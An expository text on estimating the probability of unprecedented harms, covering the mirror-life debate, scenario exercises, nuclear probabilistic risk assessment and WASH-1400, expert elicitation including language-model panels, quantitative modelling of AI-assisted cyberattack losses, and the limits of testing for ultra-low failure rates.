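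In December 2024, thirty-eight scientists, including some who had hoped to build mirror bacteria, published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) with a 299-page technical report. The paper sets out what amounts to a causal scenario, which begins with two separate lines of research. Chemists are making larger mirror molecules, and biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Once both succeed, someone could use the same assembly method with mirror parts.

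The new bacterium would then need food. Some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on these alone, so a mirror *E. coli* could too. Engineers could also enable it to digest ordinary glucose.

Next, it would have to leave the laboratory. Designers could make it depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat this safeguard, and a later researcher could remove it on purpose.

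Outside the lab, a mirror bacterium would enter people and animals as ordinary bacteria do, through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs. The immune system normally clears such bacteria, but many of the receptors that detect them fit molecules of only one handedness. Experiments show that immune cells also have trouble cutting up mirror proteins, which normally helps trigger antibody production. The bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in many species without being adapted to any of them.

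In soil and water, the viruses that kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. Mirror-image antibiotics should work on it and could protect some people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal. Adamala and colleagues conclude that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that the organisms would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They see little benefit to offset the risk, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without mirror bacteria.

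### Where critics attack the chain

Ting Zhu, who makes mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, disputes how near the first step is. Zhu (2025) reports that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and has been trying since 2016 to make a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins. Nobody can yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell from parts taken from living ones. These difficulties are a good reason to expect a long wait, but they do not make the later steps any safer.

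Slides from a National Academies workshop challenge those later steps. One slide reports that an ordinary bacterium, *Acinetobacter baylyi*, grew very poorly on mirror-image glucose and amino acids. An ordinary bacterium given mirror-image food is in the same position as a mirror bacterium given ordinary food, so researchers can test the second case without building anything dangerous. The speaker called *A. baylyi* an extreme example but expected a large handicap in general. This weakens the idea that a mirror bacterium would thrive on whatever it found. The handicap would matter less where nutrients without handedness are plentiful, as Adamala and colleagues say they are in many environments and possible hosts.

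The speaker also pointed out that some single-celled predators swallow prey indiscriminately. Some immune defences also work regardless of handedness, including small proteins that use electric charge to attack bacteria. A mirror bacterium would also lack working versions of the tools that ordinary pathogens use against their hosts, but Adamala and colleagues argue that it may not need them if the host hardly responds. Timothy Hand, an immunologist and one of their co-authors, first assumed that antibodies would cope because the body can make them against any shape. He became worried when he considered the earlier steps, because the immune system has to detect the invader before it makes many antibodies.

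There is still little direct evidence on these points. Kleinman concluded in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections* that the immune system recognises mirror peptides, which are short protein fragments, poorly. A reviewer objected that the ordinary peptides in the same experiment had produced no measurable response either, so the experiment cannot show that handedness made the difference.

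The objections make a global catastrophe seem less likely than the most alarming accounts suggest, but they are much weaker evidence that a mirror bacterium would be safe. A pathogen could still do great harm even if it had a few predators and provoked a slow immune response. Zhu compares a ban on early research to banning alternating current before cities had electricity. The comparison is weak because engineers can switch off a faulty power line but cannot recall a bacterium that is reproducing in the wild.

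Zhu supports preventing the creation of dangerous organisms but objects to restricting the research that comes before them. He proposes a checkpoint when researchers first assemble an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological parts. He argues that governments could still act then because a mirror version of the cell would be much harder to make. That is reasonable if mirror chemistry is still far behind at that point, but if it has nearly caught up, governments may have little time left. Kate Adamala would draw the line earlier, at the mirror ribosome, which Zhu wants for making drugs.

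Institutions have mostly accepted the case against creating mirror organisms. Ornes reports that UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation will not fund work leading to a mirror microbe. The United States has banned federal funding for mirror organisms. In February, WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) accepted that catastrophic harm was plausible and found few benefits beyond scientific curiosity. No group is known to be trying to create mirror organisms, but Ireland (2026) reports in *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* that the UN's scientific advisory board warned in March that continued progress could let more people attempt it.

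### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

A detailed scenario is easier to imagine than a bare claim, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign of likelihood. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off, and their average was 0.47 per cent. The second chance cannot be higher than the first, because relations break off in every case where both events happen.

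Adding detail to a scenario quickly lowers its probability. To use invented numbers, suppose that a mirror bacterium, once made, has a 10 per cent chance of escaping from the laboratory. Suppose also that 30 per cent of escapes would begin with an infected technician, and that in 20 per cent of those the technician would fly abroad before falling ill. The chance of all three events is 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent. This detailed scenario is more vivid than an escape of some kind, but about 17 times less likely.

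Someone who finds the technician's flight far-fetched can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss the danger altogether, although the chance of an escape by any route is still 10 per cent. Refuting one scenario may leave many other routes to the harm.

Working through more scenarios does not reliably fix this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had experts consider detailed possible futures for Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to well over 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were the most affected.

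There is better evidence that scenarios change what people prefer. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) found that experts who worked through several scenarios tended to favour more flexible investments. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what will happen. But the finding does not show that the experts' forecasts improved or that their investments did better.

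Scenarios are better for finding hazards and weak safeguards than for judging how likely a harm is. A team that needs a probability should estimate it from the barest description of the harm, before anyone reads a vivid account.

### Choosing which scenarios to study

Analysts cannot study every scenario, so their choice of scenarios can determine the result. Murray and colleagues divide cyberattacks by who attacks, what they attack and how, and then select the most relevant combinations. This is a sensible way to cover the possibilities, because a reviewer can see which combinations the team left out. Three Mile Island suggests that analysts should also vary how accidents develop. They would have missed that accident if they had studied ten large pipe breaks, but might have anticipated it by studying a single slow leak with confused operators.

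People who want to build a technology should not be the only ones choosing its scenarios. The participants in the 2019 meeting acted in good faith, but they had come to find exciting projects, and none of them had the training to notice the immune problem. Critics can have a stake too. Ornes reports that Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded Esvelt's early research into the risk and now helps fund the nonprofit that leads the discussion. Zhu, on the other side, runs a laboratory that restrictions could affect. Ideally, people with different stakes would choose the scenarios, and they would include specialists in whatever the technology might damage.

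Analysts should also state in advance what would show a scenario to be wrong. Adamala and colleagues ask for "compelling evidence" of safety, which leaves room for argument about what would count. Researchers could make the test more definite without building a mirror organism:

| Step in the scenario | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mirror bacteria find enough food | Many ordinary species barely grow when researchers replace the handed nutrients in a realistic mixture with mirror versions |
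| Immune systems miss them | Immune cells respond to mirror versions of bacterial molecules about as strongly as to the ordinary versions |
| Predators leave them alone | Common predators swallow and digest particles made of mirror molecules |

No single result would settle whether mirror bacteria would be dangerous, since even one that grows slowly might be dangerous if nothing attacks it. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) lists gaps in knowledge that researchers could fill without making mirror life easier to create.

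Writing such conditions down early helps, because people can otherwise explain away an awkward result. The valve failure at Davis-Besse was good evidence that a small leak could defeat a plant designed for a large one. But nobody had agreed beforehand that such an event would count against the design basis accident, and because the reactor survived, people could easily treat it as a minor fault.

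## How can the probability of an unprecedented accident be estimated?

An unprecedented accident may consist of smaller events that engineers have seen many times, such as a power cut or a pump that does not start. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the probabilities of the smaller events to estimate the probability of the accident. When one of the smaller events has no record, analysts ask specialists to estimate its probability.

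### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from a disturbance and follows what could happen next. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years. It has two backup pumps, and either one could cool the plant alone. Each pump fails once in every 100 demands, meaning the occasions when the plant needs it. The tree branches on whether the first pump works and, if it does not, whether the second one does:

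| What happens after cooling is lost | Arithmetic | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| First pump works | 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| First pump fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 | 0.000099 |
| Both pumps fail | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000001 |

The last row shows the accident, which happens about once in a million years if the pumps fail independently. No plant will run long enough to confirm that rate, but engineers can count pump failures and losses of cooling across many plants.

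A fault tree works backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose a pump fails if its motor breaks (4 times in 1,000 demands), if a valve sticks (3 in 1,000), or if a maintenance crew has left it switched off (3 in 1,000). Any one of these is enough, so the analyst joins them with an "or" gate. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − (0.996 × 0.997 × 0.997), or about 0.01. All backup cooling is lost only if both pumps fail, so the analyst joins the two pumps with an "and" gate and multiplies their failure probabilities. In a full assessment, the event tree lays out the paths to an accident, and fault trees supply the probability at each branch.

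### When one cause disables both pumps

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is correct only if one pump's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But both pumps may fail because they draw power from the same switchboard, contain the same faulty part, or are maintained by the same careless technician. Engineers call these common-cause failures.

Suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that disables both. Each pump's failure probability of 0.01 then splits into a shared part of 0.001 and a separate part of 0.009. Both pumps fail if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately:

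0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

If cooling is lost once in 100 years, the accident rate is 0.01 × 0.001081, or about 0.0000108 a year. That is eleven times the earlier figure, although neither pump has become less reliable. The shared cause accounts for more than 90 per cent of the new rate.

The result depends heavily on the shared fraction, which is hard to know. If one failure in a hundred were shared instead of one in ten, the accident rate would only double. Drawing the fault tree carefully can reveal some shared causes, such as a switchboard that appears under both pumps, but not an undiscovered manufacturing defect.

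This problem led to a disagreement in the late 1960s about how likely a reactor's emergency shutdown system was to fail. Wellock reports that E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), estimated that it would fail about once in every 1,000 times it was needed. He allowed for a single cause, such as an electrical fire, disabling several parts at once, and a shared defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The reactor manufacturer General Electric put the probability of an accident in which the system failed at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called the company's figures "fake probabilities". Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave estimates between one in 100 and one in 10,000, and even the lowest of these was tens of billions of times higher than General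 Electric's.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Engineers tried to calculate the probability of a reactor disaster long before they had the tools to do so. In 1953 the head of statistics at General Electric's Hanford works, where the company ran the government's plutonium reactors, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company realised within eight months that it could not produce realistic figures. It had trouble imagining all the paths to failure. Its statisticians were also unfamiliar with the reactors, and its engineers with the statistics.

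Fault trees, which Bell Labs created in 1962 for American ballistic missiles, made estimating the probability of a reactor accident more manageable. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also had a political reason to try again. Brookhaven's 1957 estimate of 3,400 deaths still had no credible probability, and the AEC's general manager hoped a new study would supersede it. In 1972 the agency hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to lead the study, while Saul Levine of the AEC ran it from day to day.

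The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. The team used event trees to define thousands of possible accident paths. They estimated the failure rates of safety systems with fault trees, based on data about pumps, pipes and valves and about mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. They then estimated deaths and damage for 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population, using weather records and census data.

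The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, or a chance of one in 200 each year with 100 reactors running. American plants of the type it studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years without a melt, far too short a record to check the estimate. The study predicted that most melts would kill nobody in the short term, because the containment would hold back much of the radioactivity for a time. It estimated that an accident at one of the 100 plants would quickly kill 1,000 people about once in a million years, the same as its estimate for a meteorite.

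In 1973, before doing much of the fault-tree work, Rasmussen told the AEC to expect a serious accident about once in a million reactor-years. The finished study estimated a far higher frequency of core melts, which surprised the people who worked on it. It attributed most of the risk to small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than to the huge pipe break that regulators had concentrated on.

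In response to fierce criticism of the study, the NRC set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its seven members included both critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded that combining event trees and fault trees was sound and the best available method, and that the NRC should use it more. They could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that it had greatly understated the uncertainty.

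Some of the errors the reviewers found made reactors look safer than they were. The study had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and the reviewers did not believe its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other errors made reactors look more dangerous. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities. Nobody could say how far these errors cancelled out. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, an American television programme, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

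A later industry-side report, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, was more favourable to reactors, arguing that the study's average estimate of risk was most likely 12 times too high. The industry's analysts agreed with the Lewis committee that the error ranges were too narrow, and put the factor at 13.

The committee criticized the executive summary most harshly, the only part most politicians and members of the public read. Its graphs compared reactors with air crashes, fires and hurricanes, but counted only early deaths. The study estimated that an accident with one chance in a million per reactor-year would also cause cancers, mostly over the next few decades, at an initial rate of about 170 a year. The graphs also placed very uncertain nuclear estimates beside well-measured risks, which made the estimates look more reliable than they were.

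On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), the agency said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable, but it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accidents, but could not base a decision mainly on the study's probabilities.

Ten weeks later, a stuck valve and operators' confusion caused about half the core at Three Mile Island to melt. The study had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) priorities did not reflect this. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, describes how the commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982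 the NRC's chairman considered probabilistic risk assessment important for reviewing licences and new designs and for deciding what to inspect.

Three Mile Island was good evidence that the study had ranked the dangers better than design basis accident analysis had, but much weaker evidence for the figure of one in 20,000, since a single accident is consistent with a wide range of rates.

### Asking experts

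Lewis and colleagues accepted that judgement can sometimes replace data. They pointed out that the final odds at a racecourse are subjective probabilities, yet match the results closely over many races. Bettors learn the result within minutes and can study thousands of races, whereas specialists who estimate the chance of a core melt get almost no feedback. Expert elicitation, a structured way of questioning these specialists, makes up for some of this disadvantage.

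The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Each expert makes an estimate privately and gives reasons. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments on the method's accuracy. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. This is fairly good evidence for the procedure, but many of the experiments asked students general-knowledge questions, which are a poor substitute for questions about rare accidents.

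In the IDEA protocol, experts investigate the question, estimate privately, discuss their differences, and then estimate privately again. A facilitator combines the final estimates, usually by averaging. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in the range. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports a test in which 76 people in eight groups predicted 14 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual estimates, and the second round improved the estimates further. Part of the improvement came from clearing up ambiguous wording that experts working alone would not have noticed.

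The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on a test. Along with the questions under study, the analyst asks questions from the same field whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, experts give a range they think has a 90 per cent chance of containing the answer. If an expert's ranges contain only five of ten known answers, the expert is probably overconfident, because someone whose 90 per cent ranges were accurate would do that badly about once in 600 tests. Cooke's method gives such experts little or no weight and favours those whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

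Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested the method by setting experts' weights with some of the test questions and scoring the panels on the rest. Weighted panels beat equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies on a combined score for accuracy and narrowness. The advantage came from narrower ranges, and the weighted panels were somewhat worse at matching their stated confidence. A range that is too narrow can do harm in a safety decision, so the case for weighting is less clear there than the 26 wins suggest. Test questions about accidents that have never happened are also difficult to write, and an expert who knows the failure rates of pumps may still be poor at judging how a molten core behaves.

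Bayesian updating combines an estimate with evidence that arrives later. In a simple version, the analyst decides how many tests the original estimate should count as. Suppose experts think a pump fails once in 100 demands, and the analyst counts this as one failure in 100 tests. If the pump then fails three times in 100 real tests, the new estimate is four failures in 200, or 2 per cent.

The calculation is exact, but people do it badly in their heads. In a classic experiment by Edwards, described in *Conservatism in human information processing* (1968), people judged which of two bags a handful of chips came from. One bag was 70 per cent red and 30 per cent blue, and the other was the reverse. After seeing eight red chips and four blue, most people put the chance that it was the mostly red bag at 70 to 80 per cent. The correct answer is 97 per cent. This error is a good reason to use the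 formula, but the result also depends on how firmly the analyst held the original estimate.

Suppose an analyst starts from WASH-1400's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, and a melt then occurs within the next 300. If the analyst treated the starting estimate as equivalent to 20,000 reactor-years of experience with one melt, the new rate is two melts in 20,300, or about one in 10,000. If the analyst treated it as equivalent to only 2,000 reactor-years with 0.1 melts, the starting rate is the same, but the new rate is 1.1 melts in 2,300, or about one in 2,100. An analyst who understates the initial uncertainty therefore revises the estimate too little after the first accident. This makes the main criticism of WASH-1400, that its error range was too narrow, more serious than it may sound, because the width of that range affects later estimates too.

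### Estimating the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks

The most detailed attempt to apply these methods to AI concerns cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to leading states stealing secrets. Each model has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt. Multiplying them gives the expected annual loss.

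If, hypothetically, 100 groups each attempted 20 attacks a year, with a 5 per cent success rate and $1 million of damage per success, they would cause losses of $100 million a year. If AI raised all four factors by 30 per cent, annual losses would rise to $286 million. Modest improvements in several parts of an attack can therefore increase losses more than a large improvement in one.

The researchers first estimated each factor for a world where attackers get little help from AI, using incident reports and advice from specialists. They divided an attack into steps, such as gaining access and moving through the victim's network, and assumed that it succeeds only if every step does. Experts judged the chance of each step given that the previous one had succeeded, which avoids the most obvious mistake of treating the steps as independent.

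To connect an AI model's test scores to the four factors, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty. They then asked experts to estimate how many attackers there would be, and how often each step would succeed, if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task and all easier ones. Once experts have done this for several tasks, an analyst can find the hardest task a new model solves and use the estimates for that task. A computer then draws thousands of random values from the experts' ranges and combines them into a range for the total loss.

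Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached made these estimates using the IDEA protocol. They covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on smaller companies, because it alone required up to 50 estimates from each person. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist checked the model's answers for implausible values.

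In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of October 2025 increased expected losses. An AI that could solve every task on both benchmarks increased them further. AI has improved considerably since then, so the higher setting may now be more relevant. No single factor explained the increases across all the scenarios. The largest increase at the 2025 level was in fraudulent email, but neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so that estimate depends mainly on the simulated experts' general knowledge rather than on the benchmark scores.

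Expected losses fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts argued that 2025's AI could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But the fall was partly an artefact. The original estimates had long tails of very high losses, which pulled up the average, and the simulated experts often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges. This could lower the average even if AI did not make attackers less effective.

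Murray and colleagues describe their exact numbers as illustrations of what such models can provide, and advise against using them for decisions. Their models leave out how defenders might respond and assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards, both of which probably make the risk look larger. The models also cannot cover entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the risk look smaller. As with WASH-1400, it is hard to tell which errors are larger.

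### Can language models replace the experts?

Both human and simulated experts worked on the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared directly. Their probabilities were close, differing by 6 per cent on average and never by more than 15 per cent. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars differed much more, with the simulated estimates up to 70 per cent lower. Because the model multiplies the factors together, the humans' estimate of the increase in total losses could be more than ten times higher. If the simulated experts were similarly cautious in the other eight scenarios, those results are too low.

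However, the humans may not have been right. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI baseline, apparently by overlooking that baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. The simulated experts made a different kind of mistake, sometimes estimating that an AI that could solve a harder task would help attackers less, even though the instructions said it could solve all the easier ones too.

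In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran a more thorough test of panels made entirely of language models. They gave each panel the benchmark scores of many AI systems, hid one score and asked for an estimate of it. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 as panellists, the average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other systems. But the panellists' ranges of plausible values contained the true score in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark. Like WASH-1400, the panels gave reasonable central estimates but ranges that were too narrow.

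Predicting a score from similar scores is also much easier than predicting the damage from a new kind of attack. Where no true answer was available, Lorenz and Fritz compared the models with human experts. In an earlier study of malware, two human panels had differed by 17 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.1 came within 5 points of one panel. The models were further from the experts on sea-level rise from melting ice sheets. Their middle estimates for 2050, with high warming, were about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts. Agreement was generally best close to known data and worst where the experts had to extrapolate, which is where a safety analyst most needs help.

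Giving one model several personas adds little variety to its estimates. On the ransomware questions, first estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and by only 0.5 after a round of feedback. When the same persona ran on different models, the estimates differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 after feedback. One flaw in a model can affect all of its personas, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

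These panels are still useful because rerunning them takes little time or labour. A human Delphi study with three rounds takes three or four months, and the NRC's 1990 assessment of five nuclear plants used several hundred experts over several years. When the simulated panels gave surprisingly low ransom figures, Lorenz and Fritz read their reasoning and found that the question was ambiguous. Most panellists had started from the average over all successful attacks, including those in which the victim paid nothing, but the question was about the amount paid when a victim did pay. After they clarified the wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median. An analyst could use language models this way to find badly worded questions before putting them to human experts.

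### Do the numbers help or mislead?

Supporters of numerical estimates argue that vague words hide disagreement. Two experts can both call a risk "significant" when one means a doubling of losses and the other a hundredfold increase. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues add that people can check numbers later. If a model predicts ten times more damage and none appears, its makers have to explain why. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios without estimates cannot help people weigh a risk against its costs and benefits. A regulator also needs some estimate to apply a numerical risk threshold.

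The main argument against estimating a probability is that people forget the uncertainty. The Lewis committee found that others had used WASH-1400 to judge whether reactors were acceptably safe, although the study deliberately omitted that judgement. A number can also conceal a doubtful assumption from readers who see only the final probability. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American advocacy group, objects that nuclear risk assessments assume far fewer mistakes by workers than operating experience shows.

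As a compromise, the NRC decided in 1979 to trust the method more for comparisons than for absolute values. This is often sensible, because an error that affects two designs equally does not change which one appears safer, but a comparison can still mislead if the error affects one design more than the other. Suppose an engineer proposes adding a third, identical pump to the plant described above. If all the pumps fail independently, the third one makes the accident 100 times rarer. If a tenth of failures disable every pump of that type, the accident rate falls by only about 7 per cent, from 10.8 to 10.0 per million years. A third pump of a different type, with its own power supply and maintenance crew, might come close to the hundredfold improvement. An analyst who ignored common causes would find the two proposals equally safe and would probably recommend the cheaper one.

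Touzet and colleagues find that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimated odds. This limits the harm that a bad estimate can do. For example, a rule that backup pumps must be of different types would protect the plant even if the analyst had misjudged the fraction of failures that the pumps share. They want the same combination for AI, but acknowledge that firm guarantees are difficult to give for systems whose internal workings developers do not understand. AI analysts would then have to rely more on numerical estimates than nuclear analysts do, although they have less data to base them on.

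Who produces the estimate, and why, also matters. The AEC wanted WASH-1400 to reassure the public, and the NRC's short history suggests that PRA became more useful once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology. AI companies have a similar interest in reassuring results about their own models. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should do the modelling and independent experts should audit it. The auditors would need to be able to follow the calculations, which the Lewis committee often could not do with WASH-1400.

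## How far should a very small probability be trusted?

General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown is extreme, but safety analyses often produce probabilities of one in a million or one in a billion. Nobody can observe a rate that low before a technology is in use. People who rely on such a figure can test the system for as long as is practical, consider how likely the analysis is to contain a mistake, and compare earlier estimates of the same kind with what happened.

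### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. An engineer who has seen n tests without a failure can ask how large p could be before that record would be surprising, which by convention means it had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the largest such p is about 3/n.

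An engineer who sees no failures in 300 tests can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in 100 uses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confident" has a narrow meaning here. It means that if the true failure rate were above one in 100, the chance of passing all 300 tests would be at most 5 per cent. The probability that the rate is below one in 100 also depends on what the engineer had reason to believe before the tests, so it may not be 95 per cent.

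Aviation shows how demanding the rule becomes. Under American guidance, a catastrophic failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the life of all aircraft of one type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) derives a maximum failure rate from this. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. If there are 100 ways for the aircraft to fail catastrophically, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy running continuously.

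*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) is the source of an often-quoted figure of 114,000 years of testing. The figure rests on a target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, or about one in ten billion per hour. A system that just met this target would run for ten billion hours on average before failing. With ten copies on test at once, the first failure would take a billion hours on average, which is 114,155 years. A single failure would still be weak evidence of the failure rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system met the target, the ten copies would have to run for about 340,000 years without a failure.

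Testing inputs faster than they arrive in use can shorten the wait for a failure. Butler and Finelli calculate that the wait falls to 1.3 years if a system receives only one input a day and a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so this approach would save little time.

Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem either. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives data from the debugging of a military-style command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the average wait then expected before the next failure. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In some large systems,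 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long run without failures to rule that out.

The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a car might eventually aim for one fatal accident in ten billion miles. By 2020 the developer Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads. Even if there had been no fatal accidents in those miles, the rule of three would have shown only that the rate was below about one in seven million miles, which is 1,500 times the target.

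### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Engineers rarely rely on testing alone. They also know who wrote the software, how they wrote it, and what checks it went through. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this knowledge adds to the evidence from testing.

Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about how reliable a program is. Under one standard way of representing this ignorance, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about one chance in 1,000 of lasting another million. An observer who sees an even chance of another million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have been almost that confident before the test began.

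The company's past successes might justify believing that its new product will meet its target. If n earlier products made by the same method all met their targets, and the observer had no prior opinion of the method, the next product has a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. After ten successes out of ten, that probability is 11/12, so the new product still has a 1 in 12 chance of falling short. This calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and engineers have no agreed way to measure how similar two programs are.

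Other evidence has limits too. Several teams can write the program separately and have their versions vote, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification may leave out something about the world. Combining all this evidence strengthens the case, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that it falls far short of closing a gap of several powers of ten. They reasoned that modest evidence about the method supports only a modest starting belief, which testing then improves by a modest amount.

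Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought the argument still held. Cheaper computers had made it possible to run far more simulated tests, but this made errors in the simulator, or in the program that checks the results, matter more. They also corrected readers who believed the argument set a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, explaining that the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Requirements had meanwhile moved in the wrong direction. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

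One sensible response is to avoid relying on a very small probability. Under British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s, analysts could not assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A designer who needed greater reliability had to add a separate safeguard.

### Assuming the worst about what is unknown

Bayesian calculations need a starting belief about how likely each possible failure rate is, and few engineers can justify one. If they choose a mathematically convenient curve, they add assumptions they cannot defend, and those assumptions may determine the answer when the data contain few or no failures. In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the engineer states only what the evidence supports, such as 90 per cent confidence that a program has no dangerous faults. The calculation then uses whichever starting belief consistent with that statement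 gives the most pessimistic result.

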